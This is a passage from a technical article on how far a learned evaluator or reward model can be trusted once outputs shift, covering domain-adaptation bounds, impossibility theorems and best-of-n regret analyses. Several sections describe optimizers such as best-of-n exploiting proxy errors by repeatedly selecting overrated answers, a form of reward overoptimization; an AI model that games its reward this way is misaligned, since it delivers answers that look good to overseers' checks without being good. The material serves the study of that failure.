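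Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid λ by making a different assumption. They start with the one evaluator that developers have and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on old outputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement with the evaluator on new outputs minus its rate on old outputs. They assume that the correct verdicts' discrepancy with the evaluator, measured the same way, is no larger than the critic's. Under that assumption, the evaluator's error on new outputs is at most its error on old outputs plus the critic's discrepancy.

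The argument for this assumption is that training pushes the critic to disagree with the evaluator, while nothing pushes the correct verdicts away from it. That seems reasonable when the shift has nothing to do with the evaluator, but less safe under best-of-n, which selects outputs by the evaluator's scores and so tends to find the ones it overrates. The method also depends on finding a strong critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a weak critic makes the bound look tighter when it may be false.

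### Scores instead of verdicts

A reward model gives scores, and a score can be slightly or badly wrong. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms*, extend the divergence to this case. Let L_S(h, h′) be the average loss between two scoring functions on old outputs, for instance the average absolute difference between their scores, and let L_T(h, h′) be the same for new outputs. The discrepancy distance is

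disc(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′)|.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the discrepancy distance equals half the HΔH-divergence. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate either one if the loss is bounded and H is not too complex.

Suppose every scoring function in H gives an answer a fixed number of points, between 0 and 1, per hundred words. The average difference between two functions is then the difference between their rates times the average length in hundreds of words. If the average length rises from 200 to 500 words, the discrepancy distance is 3 points. Two distributions with the same average length have a discrepancy distance of zero, however different they are otherwise, because the average difference between any two functions in H is the same under both.

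If the true scores also come from a function in H, the reward model's average loss changes by at most the discrepancy distance. If they don't, the bound needs an extra term for how far the best scoring function for old outputs is from the best one for new outputs. This version avoids the factor of three but requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, which absolute error does and squared error does not. Finding the best function for new outputs also still takes new labels. Most of the bounds in a table that Redko and colleagues compiled similarly contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

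### The chi-squared bound

In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz (2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found them all vacuous, meaning too loose to guarantee anything. Sampling terms accounted for much of the looseness. Weighting old examples by their density ratios gave the tightest bound that could be estimated where the old and new distributions overlap.

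Density ratios also lead to a simple bound that multiplies the old error instead of adding to it. Let e be the proxy's score for an output minus its true value, and let w be the output's density ratio. Weighting old outputs by w turns averages over the source into averages over the target, so E_T[e] = E_S[w·e]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values:

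|E_T[e]| ≤ √E_S[w²] · √E_S[e²].

The average of w² over the source is the same as the average of w over the target, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. So

gap between proxy and truth ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on old outputs.

The bound requires covariate shift but does not involve a class H or a λ. It becomes infinite if the target includes outputs that the source could never produce, as may happen with evolutionary search.

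For the evaluator of short and long answers, 1 + χ² is 2.78 and the bound on the new error is 48.6%, almost the same as the total variation bound. The two bounds differ more when the old error is smaller. If it were 0.85% instead of 8.5%, the total variation bound would still be 40.9%, while the chi-squared bound would fall to 15.4%.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the chi-squared bound to language models optimized against a learned reward model. They call √(1 + χ²) the coverage coefficient. Their full bound has two more terms, one for scoring only a finite number of prompts and answers, and one for clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. Scoring more prompts with the reward model shrinks the sampling term but doesn't reduce the reward model's errors.

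The distribution of outputs can change because users send different prompts or because the model answers prompts differently. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient, with the policy coefficient taken at the prompt where the policy shifts most. If coding questions go from 10% to 50% of prompts, the prompt coefficient is √2.78, or 1.67. Best-of-100 has a policy coefficient of at most 7.1, so together they can multiply the old root-mean-square error by up to 11.8. Developers can fix the prompt problem by labelling more coding questions, but to fix the policy problem they need to optimize less or label the new policy's answers.

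Tang and colleagues also mention that preference labels usually don't reveal the reward model's mean squared error. Adding 0.3 to every score would shift each score's error by 0.3 without changing any comparison between answers. A developer who knows only that a reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly therefore can't fill in the mean squared error in the formula.

### The bounds in the running example

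The running example's proxy has a mean squared error of 0.001, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.032. For best-of-n, Mroueh's chi-squared formula implies that 1 + χ² is at most n²/(2n−1). More crudely, best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can raise the average size of the error from 0.001 to at most 0.001n.

| n | Actual gap between proxy and truth | Chi-squared bound | n times the old error | Total variation bound |
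|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The chi-squared bound is seven times too high at n = 10 and nearly right at n = 1,000. The bound uses Cauchy–Schwarz, which is exact when outputs become more likely in proportion to how wrong the proxy is about them. At n = 10, about 98% of 1 + χ² comes from ordinary answers, because selection replaces mediocre answers with good ones, which does no harm. At n = 1,000, about 86% comes from worthless answers. The bound grows roughly with the square root of n, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n's losses grow at that rate in some cases.

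Reinforcement learning can make the chi-squared bound useless even when the policy changes only slightly at each word. Suppose an answer has 500 words, each chosen independently, and 1 + χ² is 1.02 for each word. These values multiply to about 20,000 for the whole answer, giving a coverage coefficient of about 141. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound is then uninformative unless the reward model's root-mean-square error on the old distribution is below 0.007. The actual gap could still be tiny if the policy's changes are stylistic and unrelated to the reward model's errors.

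A high bound is therefore not evidence that a proxy has failed. For example, a different proxy could score every answer correctly except for 1 in 1,000, which are perfect answers that it scores 0. It has the same mean squared error as the running example's proxy, so its chi-squared bound at n = 1,000 is also 0.71. But best-of-1,000 would almost never return a misjudged answer, so the actual gap would be close to zero. The bound is the same for both proxies because it doesn't depend on which answers they get wrong.

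When the bound is low enough, it gives a useful guarantee. Developers can measure the average proxy score of the selected answers without labels, and subtracting the bound gives a minimum for their average true quality. In the running example, this minimum is 0.77 at n = 100, well above the base policy's average of 0.50. The minimum stays above 0.50 until n is nearly 500, and the true quality does so until about n = 690.

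That calculation assumes the proxy's error on the old distribution is known. Developers who labelled 1,000 base-policy answers and found no proxy errors could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below 0.3%. If scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, their chi-squared bound would be 0.13 at n = 10 and 0.39 at n = 100. From about n = 670, the bound would exceed 1, the largest possible error, so it would be uninformative even if the proxy were perfect.

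## Why can old data alone not settle whether the proxy still works?

Most of the bounds on a proxy's error on new outputs include a term for how far the outputs have shifted. Some also include λ, which is large when no single evaluator is accurate on both the old and new outputs. Perhaps these terms appear only because the method is naive: it takes an evaluator that did well on old outputs and bounds how badly it could do on new ones. A better method might also use the new outputs, which are easy to collect without labels.

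In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues considered algorithms that receive any number of labelled examples from the source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution. They proved that no such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if we assume only covariate shift and a small divergence between the two distributions, or only covariate shift and a small λ. By the bound in the previous section, a small divergence and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

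### Odd and even answers

Their first example uses points on a line, which we can treat as answer lengths. Suppose every old answer has an odd number of words, from 1 to 1,999, and every new answer has an even number, from 2 to 2,000, with all lengths in each group equally likely. All the old answers are bad and all the new ones are good. Each evaluator in the available class, H, accepts any answer shorter than its own cutoff.

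Covariate shift holds, because the right verdict depends only on the length and no length has two verdicts. The divergence is also tiny. Two cutoff rules disagree on a range of lengths, and any range contains almost as many odd numbers as even ones, with a difference of at most one. The old and new probabilities of a range therefore differ by at most 0.001, and the HΔH-divergence, which doubles the largest difference, is 0.002. If the points lie on a line of length 1 at a spacing of ξ, the divergence is of order ξ. (The paper gives it as exactly ξ, though its own definition makes it about 4ξ. The argument works either way.)

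A rule that rejects everything is right about every old answer and wrong about every new one. H also contains a rule that accepts everything, which is right about every new answer. But any cutoff that accepts some of the new answers accepts at least as large a share of the old ones, so the two error rates always add up to at least 1, and λ is 1.

In real data, the two groups often have no answers in common. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples. Any pattern of labels in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Long answers from a language model almost never repeat word for word, so developers' data can do little to contradict the assumption of covariate shift.

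### Two worlds with the same data

The proof of the theorem adds a second possible world. In both worlds, the old answers have odd lengths and are bad, and the new answers have even lengths. The new answers are all good in one world and all bad in the other. An algorithm is given labelled old answers and unlabelled new ones, so its data is the same in both worlds.

Whatever evaluator the algorithm produces, its verdict on each new answer is right in exactly one of the two worlds. Its error rates on new answers in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Whether this happens in the all-good world or the all-bad world may depend on the random samples the algorithm receives. But because every possible pair of samples leads to an error rate of at least 50% in at least one world, there must be a world where the probability of such an error rate is at least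 50%. This is no better than tossing a coin, and more data of the same kind would not help.

The worlds differ in λ, which is 1 if the new answers are good and 0 if they are bad. A developer who knew that λ was small could rule out the all-good world, but λ depends on the verdicts on the new answers, and the developer doesn't have those verdicts.

The theorem's argument about learning an evaluator also applies to validating an existing one. An evaluator that passes 90% of the new answers has an error of 10% if those answers are all good and 90% if they are all bad. Any upper bound on its error that developers compute from old labels and unlabelled new answers is the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90% to be valid in both. For any pass-or-fail proxy, the errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so a bound that is valid in both must be at least 50%. This is true whether the validation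 set has 2,000 examples or 2 billion, and even if the proxy got all of them right.

Letting the bound fail 5% of the time does not avoid the problem. In whichever world the proxy's error is at least 50%, the bound must be at least 50% in 95% of samples. Samples from the other world look the same, so the bound must be that high just as often there.

Optimization makes this uncertainty worse because it produces outputs that the proxy scores highly. If the proxy passes every new answer, old data can't rule out an error rate of 0% or 100% on those answers, so the only upper bound guaranteed to hold is 100%.

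The argument weakens if the old data occasionally include an answer on which the worlds differ, since one label on such an answer would be enough to tell which world is real. But if only one old answer in a million has an even length, developers would need to label about 3 million old answers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Best-of-n is a much more favourable case because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. The new answers together must therefore have made up at least 1/n of the old ones. Two worlds that disagreed about all of best-of-10's answers would also disagree about at least a tenth of the base policy's answers, and 30 random labels would probably reveal which world is real. Developers know this limit from how best-of-n works, but the algorithms in the theorem don't have that information. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning offer no comparable protection.

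### When one rule is nearly right about both

The other theorem concerns a small λ. Ben-David and colleagues lead up to it with two examples about reweighting, which means giving more weight to old data points that resemble the new ones.

Suppose old answers are spread evenly between 1 and 1,000 words, and those from 701 to 900 words are bad while the rest are good. New answers all have more than 900 words. The evaluators are again cutoff rules. The best one for old answers accepts anything up to 700 words and misjudges only the longest 10%, while accepting everything would misjudge 20%.

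If the new answers are good, the 700-word cutoff misclassifies all of them. Reweighting concentrates the weight on old answers with more than 900 words, which are all good, so it selects the rule that accepts every answer. This reduces the error on new answers from 100% to 0%.

Now suppose the new answers are bad. The old labels and the new lengths are the same as before, so reweighting again leads to the rule that accepts everything. That rule is now wrong about every new answer, while the unweighted cutoff of 700 words would be right about all of them. λ is at most 0.2 in both cases, so each has a rule that does fairly well on old and new answers together. But nobody can tell from the old labels and new lengths whether reweighting will help or do serious harm.

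As first stated, the failure example breaks covariate shift, since a 950-word answer is good in the old data and bad in the new. It therefore doesn't show that reweighting can fail when the truth about each answer stays fixed. The proof of the theorem fixes this by giving old answers above 900 words only odd lengths and new ones only even lengths. No length is then both good and bad, whether the long new answers are good or bad. A cutoff rule can still barely distinguish the two sets of lengths, so a method that picks weights to minimize the divergence will still rely on the long old answers.

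### A cap on density ratios

As with best-of-n, any cap on density ratios limits how many times larger an evaluator's error can be on new outputs than on old ones. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that this limit may guarantee nothing if even the best available evaluator often errs on old outputs. With a cap of 2, for example, an evaluator that is wrong about half of the old outputs could be wrong about all of the new ones.

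*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows how much data this case can require. Suppose half of all possible answers are good and half are bad, in no recognizable pattern. Old answers are drawn evenly from all of them. New answers are drawn evenly from only the good half or only the bad half, and the developers know this but don't know which half. No density ratio exceeds 2, and a single label on a new answer would reveal which half it is. Without one, the developers have to wait until a new answer matches an old answer that somebody has labelled.

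If there are N possible answers, and the developers want an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the theorem says that no algorithm can guarantee it when the total number of labelled old answers and unlabelled new ones is below

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N).

For ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, N is 10^40. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the developers would need at least 8 × 10^19 examples to replace that one label. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where nearly all the examples can be unlabelled, so the number of labels needed returns to its usual level. That helps when unlabelled outputs are easy to produce, but not when this many are needed.

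### Making old and new outputs look alike

Many practical methods of domain adaptation are designed to remove the shift. They train a neural network to convert inputs into features that have the same distribution for old and new inputs and that let a classifier do well on old labels. This is meant to make the classifier do well on new inputs too.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example where matching old and new inputs goes wrong. Old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and new ones between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, so one rule labels every input correctly. The network then adds 1 to each old input and subtracts 1 from each new one, so both groups end up spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. But the inputs with label 1 are in the upper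 half of that range for the old group and the lower half for the new group. Any classifier that uses the converted inputs therefore has error rates on the two groups that add up to 1, so the better it does on old inputs, the worse it does on new ones. Matching has reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1.

They also prove a general lower bound. Let d_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1, between the old and new shares of good and bad labels. Let d_Z be the same distance between the old and new features. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

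old error + new error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

If half of old answers and 90% of new ones are good, and the features match perfectly, the bound implies that the error rates on old and new answers add up to at least 7%. This is far from tight, because they actually add up to at least 40%, whatever share of answers the evaluator passes. Because the features match, it must pass the same share of old and new answers. If it passes 50%, it wrongly fails at least 40% of the new ones, and if it passes 90%, it wrongly passes at least 40% of the old ones.

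Optimization is supposed to raise the share of good answers, but an evaluator with perfectly matched features would pass the same share of answers after optimization as before. It could not detect an improvement or a decline, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to check optimized outputs.

Zhao and colleagues tested a matching method on three datasets of digits, two handwritten and one from photographs of house numbers, with each digit's share varying between datasets. In all four transfers, accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined, while accuracy on the old one kept improving. This fits their bound, though other flaws in the training method could produce a similar curve.

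### Declining to judge

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows an evaluator to abstain, but requires that it rarely give a wrong verdict on new inputs and rarely abstain on old ones. The paper calls this PQ learning, where P is the old distribution and Q is the new one.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled old inputs. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with the first on old inputs but disagrees with it on many new ones. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree, and it repeats the search with the remaining new inputs until it finds no more such classifiers.

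This works if the true labelling rule belongs to the class. The true rule agrees with the trained classifier on all the old examples, because the classifier fits them perfectly. If the classifier were wrong about many of the remaining new inputs, the true rule would count as a rival and the search would continue, so few errors can remain when the search stops. For a very simple class, such as the cutoff rules, 100,000 labelled old inputs and 100,000 unlabelled new ones are enough for 95% confidence that the classifier errs on at most about 6% of new inputs and abstains on at most about 3% of old ones.

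The guarantee does not limit how often the evaluator abstains on new inputs, which is what a developer would most like to know. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that no such limit is possible in general because the old and new distributions may be very different. In the odd-and-even example, the true rule could be "even lengths are good", which is not a cutoff rule. If the developers add this rule to the class, Rejectron finds it as a rival and abstains on every new answer. Without it, Rejectron finds no rival and never abstains, even though it may be wrong about every new answer.

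Goldwasser and colleagues give a useful limit when old and new outputs overlap more. If no output is more than n times as likely as before, the evaluator abstains on new outputs at most n times as often as on old ones. An evaluator that abstains on 1% of the base policy's answers would therefore abstain on at most 10% of best-of-10's answers, but for best-of-100 the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

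The known guarantees also weaken when no rule in the class is exactly right. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the tightest guarantee so far. Suppose the rule with the lowest combined error is wrong on 1% of old inputs and 1% of new ones, no rule does better on old inputs, and the evaluator may abstain on 10% of old inputs. Their method then guarantees an error of at most about 21% on new inputs. Their main advance is speed. Earlier methods were slow for many classes of rules, and theirs is much faster when the old inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution.

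A cruder option is to accept or reject the whole new distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires the classifier to have low error on new inputs whenever the test accepts, and requires the test to accept nearly always if the input distribution has not changed. One of the paper's tests compares averages, variances, correlations and similar statistics of the old and new inputs, and rejects if any differ too much. This test is quick to compute and needs no new labels.

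But they prove that no such test can guarantee an error much below λ. The odd and even answers have average lengths of 1,000 and 1,001 words and the same variance, so such a test could easily accept them. The definition also allows a test to reject any distribution that has changed at all. Optimized outputs have always changed, so developers may learn nothing new from a rejection. A stricter version of the definition also requires the test to accept small changes, and the method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues satisfies it too.

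### Are the bad cases too contrived?

A natural objection to these theorems is that they depend on worlds no sensible person would take seriously, such as one where an answer becomes good when it gains a word and has an even length. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) make a version of this objection in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, criticizing worst-case analysis for emphasizing cases that are hard but rare. They instead assign a probability to each combination of old distribution, new distribution and labelling rule, and measure an algorithm by its average error over all of them. By this measure, the best algorithm gives each new input the label that is most probable given the data.

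The two worlds produce the same old data, so seeing that data cannot change their relative probabilities. Even after a million old labels, someone who starts out 99% or 50% confident that the new answers are all good should be exactly as confident as before. If the probability is 99%, the best evaluator accepts the answers and has an average error of 1%, but that low error comes from the starting probability. Dong and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about new labels that remains after seeing the data sets a minimum error for any algorithm.

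Developers can reasonably dismiss the odd-and-even world, as the objection says, but they do so because of what they believe about answers and lengths. The theorems show that some belief of this kind is needed, whether about smoothness, a class of rules that contains the truth, or how the new outputs arose. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies imitation learning when the environment changes, similarly concludes that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions about structure or a willingness not to act in some situations.

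Bad cases also deserve more attention under optimization. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an adversary who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can repeat it, raising a negligible error rate to 100%. They tested this with handwritten letters, filling the new data with copies of letters that the classifier had misread. Methods that choose when to abstain without using the new data cannot handle this, because any one of those letters may look normal. Their method uses the new data, so it can detect the suspicious cluster.

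An optimizer selects for high scores rather than errors, so it isn't an adversary in this sense. But bad answers that the proxy overrates have high scores, so an optimizer tends to find them and produce them repeatedly, much as an adversary would. If a reward model has held up well on new users and new topics, that is some evidence that it will hold up on the next group of users. It is much weaker evidence about the answers that best-of-1,000 will select, because nobody used the reward model's scores to choose those earlier users or topics.

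## What can be guaranteed when a system picks outputs by an imperfect proxy?

The chi-squared bound limits how far the selected answers' scores can exceed their true quality on average. It doesn't measure how much better the system's answers could have been, which Huang and colleagues study.

The framework covers one prompt at a time. A selection method may draw any number of answers from the base policy and use each answer's proxy score and its probability under the base policy, but not its true quality. The proxy's error, ε², is the mean squared difference between score and true quality over the base policy's answers. Developers can estimate ε² by labeling a random sample of those answers with their true quality, so it formalizes what validation measures.

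Regret is the average true quality of some better policy, which Huang and colleagues call the comparator, minus the average true quality of the selected answers. How hard the comparator is to match depends on its coverage, C. This is its average density ratio relative to the base policy, taken over its own answers, or one plus the chi-squared divergence. If the comparator picks at random from the best 1% of the base policy's answers, each of those answers becomes 100 times as likely, so C is 100. (A larger C means that the base policy covers the comparator less well.)

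### The regret that no method can avoid

Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method, and every C from 16 up to the largest value the base policy allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

Suppose the base policy's answers fall into 100 equally common types, and the proxy scores every answer 0.5. One type is actually worth 0.6, and the other 99 are worth 0.5. The proxy's mean squared error ε² is then 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001, and a comparator that always returns the better type has a coverage C of 100. Because all the scores are the same, they can't be used to identify the better type. Any method must return at least one of the types no more than 1% of the time, and if that is the better type, the regret is at least 0.099, which is close to the √(C·ε²) value of 0.1.

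More computation doesn't help, because any additional answers would also score 0.5. The missing information is about true quality, and the method can only query the proxy.

The general proof also uses a proxy that gives every answer the same score. It then chooses the true values to suit the method. If the method strays far from the base policy, the answers it favours turn out to be bad, and the comparator is the base policy itself. If the method stays close, the good answers turn out to be elsewhere, and the comparator goes there. So neither a bold method nor a cautious one escapes the limit. (The true values in this proof can be negative or very large, although the framework otherwise confines them to a fixed range. The example of 100 types shows that the problem also arises with bounded values.)

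The limit describes the worst case for given values of C and ε². In the running example, ε² is 0.001, and a comparator that returns the best 1% of answers has an average quality of 0.995. The limit is then about 0.08, but best-of-31 has a regret of only 0.06 because the example is easier than the worst case.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

Let R be the largest possible true quality or score, with 0 the smallest. Huang and colleagues prove that once n is large enough compared with C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

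R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

As the number of draws n grows, the loss from not finding a good enough answer among them shrinks, but the loss from trusting the proxy grows.

The proof compares best-of-n with a hypothetical selector that knows the comparator's probabilities and uses the same n draws to imitate it. This selector accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its density ratio. It imitates the comparator poorly when n is small, and this error is the part of the bound that shrinks as n grows. Best-of-n always picks the highest proxy score among the same draws, so its score is at least as high as the hypothetical selector's. The chi-squared argument then limits the average gap between proxy score and true quality to at most about √(C·ε²) for the hypothetical selector. For best-of-n the limit is about √(n·ε²), because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely.

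To find the best n, write A for R·C·log(R/ε) and minimize A/n + ε√n. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n = (2A/ε)^(2/3).

At this n, both parts are proportional to (A·ε²)^(1/3). The best guarantee for best-of-n therefore scales with the cube root of the mean squared error, whereas the limit for all methods scales with the square root. Reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 1,000 would lower the limit by a factor of about 32, but the best-of-n guarantee by a factor of only about 10 (ignoring the logarithm).

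The growing part of the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose half of the answers have both a quality and a score of 0.59. Another 1% have a quality of 0.5 but a score of 0.6, and the rest have accurate scores below 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.0001, and a comparator that returns only the 0.59 answers has a coverage of 2. Best-of-100 returns an overrated answer 63% of the time, so its regret is about 0.06, compared with a √(n·ε²) of 0.1. At n = 1,000, the regret could be about three times as large with the same mean squared error, if one answer in 1,000 were overrated by 0.32.

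Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can't improve on the cube-root rate in general. For every n, there is a case with a small C in which the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. If n is small, no method has enough draws to compete with the comparator, and if n is large, best-of-n overfits the proxy. The bad case can depend on n, so a different n might do well there. But developers who know only C and ε² can't choose an n that guarantees the square-root rate.

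Best-of-n does better if the comparator's largest density ratio, C∞, is also small. The regret from not finding a good answer then shrinks exponentially, like e^(−n/C∞), instead of like 1/n. With n of about C∞·log(R/ε), the total regret is at most of order √(C∞·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor.

C is an average and C∞ is a maximum, so C∞ can be much larger than C. If a comparator behaves like the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise returns an answer that the base policy gives with probability one in a million, C is about 2 and C∞ is about 1,000. The two can be equal when answers are either right or wrong. If the base policy is right 20% of the time, a comparator that returns only the base policy's right answers makes each of them five times as likely, so C and C∞ are both 5.

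### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-n, the number of draws determines both how widely the system searches and how far it trusts the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight of (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below the cutoff λ. The algorithm works as follows:

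1. Draw n answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights of these answers average 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Calculate the largest weight any answer could have, M = (R − λ)/β.
4. Go through a batch of n answers, accepting each with a probability of its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.

If the algorithm accepts none of the candidate answers, it returns one extra draw from the base policy. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same n answers for both stages and used best-of-n instead if none was accepted.

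In the running example, the theory recommends a β of roughly 0.0032 for a comparator with C = 100. At β = 0.0032, the cutoff is about 0.92, and no answer becomes more than 25 times as likely as before. The algorithm accepts about one draw in 25 and returns a worthless answer 2.5% of the time. The average true quality is 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 of best-of-31. This average stays the same however many answers the system draws, unlike the average for best-of-n.

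The guarantee follows from three comparisons. Write C_β for the coverage of the pessimistic policy, which is one plus its chi-squared divergence.

- The comparator's true quality exceeds its average score by at most √(C·ε²).
- The comparator's average score exceeds the pessimistic policy's by at most β(C − C_β)/2, because the pessimistic policy has the best possible score after the penalty.
- The pessimistic policy's average score exceeds its true quality by at most √(C_β·ε²).

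Adding these up leaves ε√C_β − βC_β/2 as the only part that involves C_β. This is largest when √C_β = ε/β, where it equals ε²/(2β). So

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Choosing β = ε/√C makes the right-hand side 2√(C·ε²), which is eight times the limit for all methods. This calculation assumes the exact pessimistic policy, but Huang and colleagues show that the algorithm achieves the same guarantee, up to a constant, once n is somewhat larger than R/β. They call the algorithm scaling-monotonic because the guarantee holds for every larger n. Actual quality can still fall as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

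The recommended β depends on C and ε², which developers may not know. In the running example, mistakes in β do little harm. The average quality is still 0.92 if β is ten times too small and 0.91 if it is ten times too large. Tenfold errors in n would give best-of-3 and best-of-310, with average qualities of 0.75 and 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates β's advantage, since changing β tenfold changes the largest density ratio only about threefold.

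### Results on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 school-level mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and repeatedly drew samples of 8,192 from them. This table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, for the smallest of their four reward models (OASST) and the largest (ArmoRM).

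| Base model | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single random answer for every base model, and pessimism prevented this. With ArmoRM, best-of-n did better, by more than 10 points for Mistral-7B. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. Drawing more answers to such a problem is safe, and pessimism only hinders the selection.

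The comparison is also somewhat unfair to best-of-n, because Huang and colleagues tuned β for pessimism but fixed n at 8,192. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to each answer being either right or wrong, which makes C and C∞ equal. That seems plausible, but it means the experiments haven't tested tasks where the theory predicts a real advantage for pessimism.

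Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same decline at much smaller n. When OASST was used to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it penalizes all departures from the base policy, whether or not the proxy is likely to be wrong about them. They instead use a second network to detect unusual answers and subtract a penalty from those answers' scores. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%.

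*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to adjust how cautious to be for each prompt. The method estimates how the highest proxy scores are distributed, then moves toward best-of-n when very high scores are rare, or toward pessimism when many answers score near the maximum. It needs no true labels, and it improved results in the paper's experiments. But scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the top answers are good. If the worthless answers in the running example were perfect, every proxy score would stay the same, but the best policy would be to draw as many answers as possible.

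### Measuring success by win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the original analysis, which Block worked on, was too pessimistic about best-of-n. They object to both of its measurements. The first assumes that answers have a true numerical quality, which may not exist because developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers. The second, mean squared error, depends on the scale of the scores, which makes no difference to best-of-n.

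Sriraman and Block instead use the pairwise error, e, which is how often the proxy ranks two random answers from the base policy in the wrong order. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer beats a random answer from the base policy. Ties count as half in both measures. Regret is now the comparator's win rate minus the method's.

They also replace C with E_M, the share of the comparator's probability removed by a cap that keeps every answer at most M times as likely as under the base policy. For a comparator that returns the best 1% of answers, a cap of 100 removes nothing and a cap of 50 removes half.

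They prove that for any selection method, there is a case where the win-rate regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of

M·e + E_M

over all M. Best-of-n with the right n matches this up to a logarithm, so no other method can do much better in the worst case. The earlier proof that best-of-n falls short doesn't carry over, because it relies on rare answers with a large effect on average quality. Such answers have little effect on the win rate.

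This result makes best-of-n look better mainly by changing what counts as success. The guarantee is weak for real reward models. One step of the proof shows that best-of-n's win rate according to the proxy can exceed its true win rate by at most n·e, where e is the proxy's pairwise error rate. A reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly has e = 0.25, so this limit reaches 1 and becomes uninformative at n = 4. In the running example, e is about 0.002, so the limit reaches 1 at n = 500.

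Evaluators often measure win rate against a stronger model instead of the base policy. The guarantee then weakens by a factor of the largest density ratio of the stronger model to the base policy, which could be enormous for long answers.

Sriraman and Block also show that the chi-squared method can do much worse than a simpler rule when win rate is the goal. In one version of their example, 95% of the answers are ordinary, just under 5% are excellent and one in 10,000 is terrible. The proxy scores these 0, 0.05 and 1, so it ranks ordinary and excellent answers correctly but puts terrible ones far above both. The simpler rule, which picks at random from the top 5% of scores, returns a terrible answer 0.2% of the time. The chi-squared method weights answers by their scores, so even with the best β it returns a terrible answer 3.9% of the time, and its win-rate regret is about 19 times as high.

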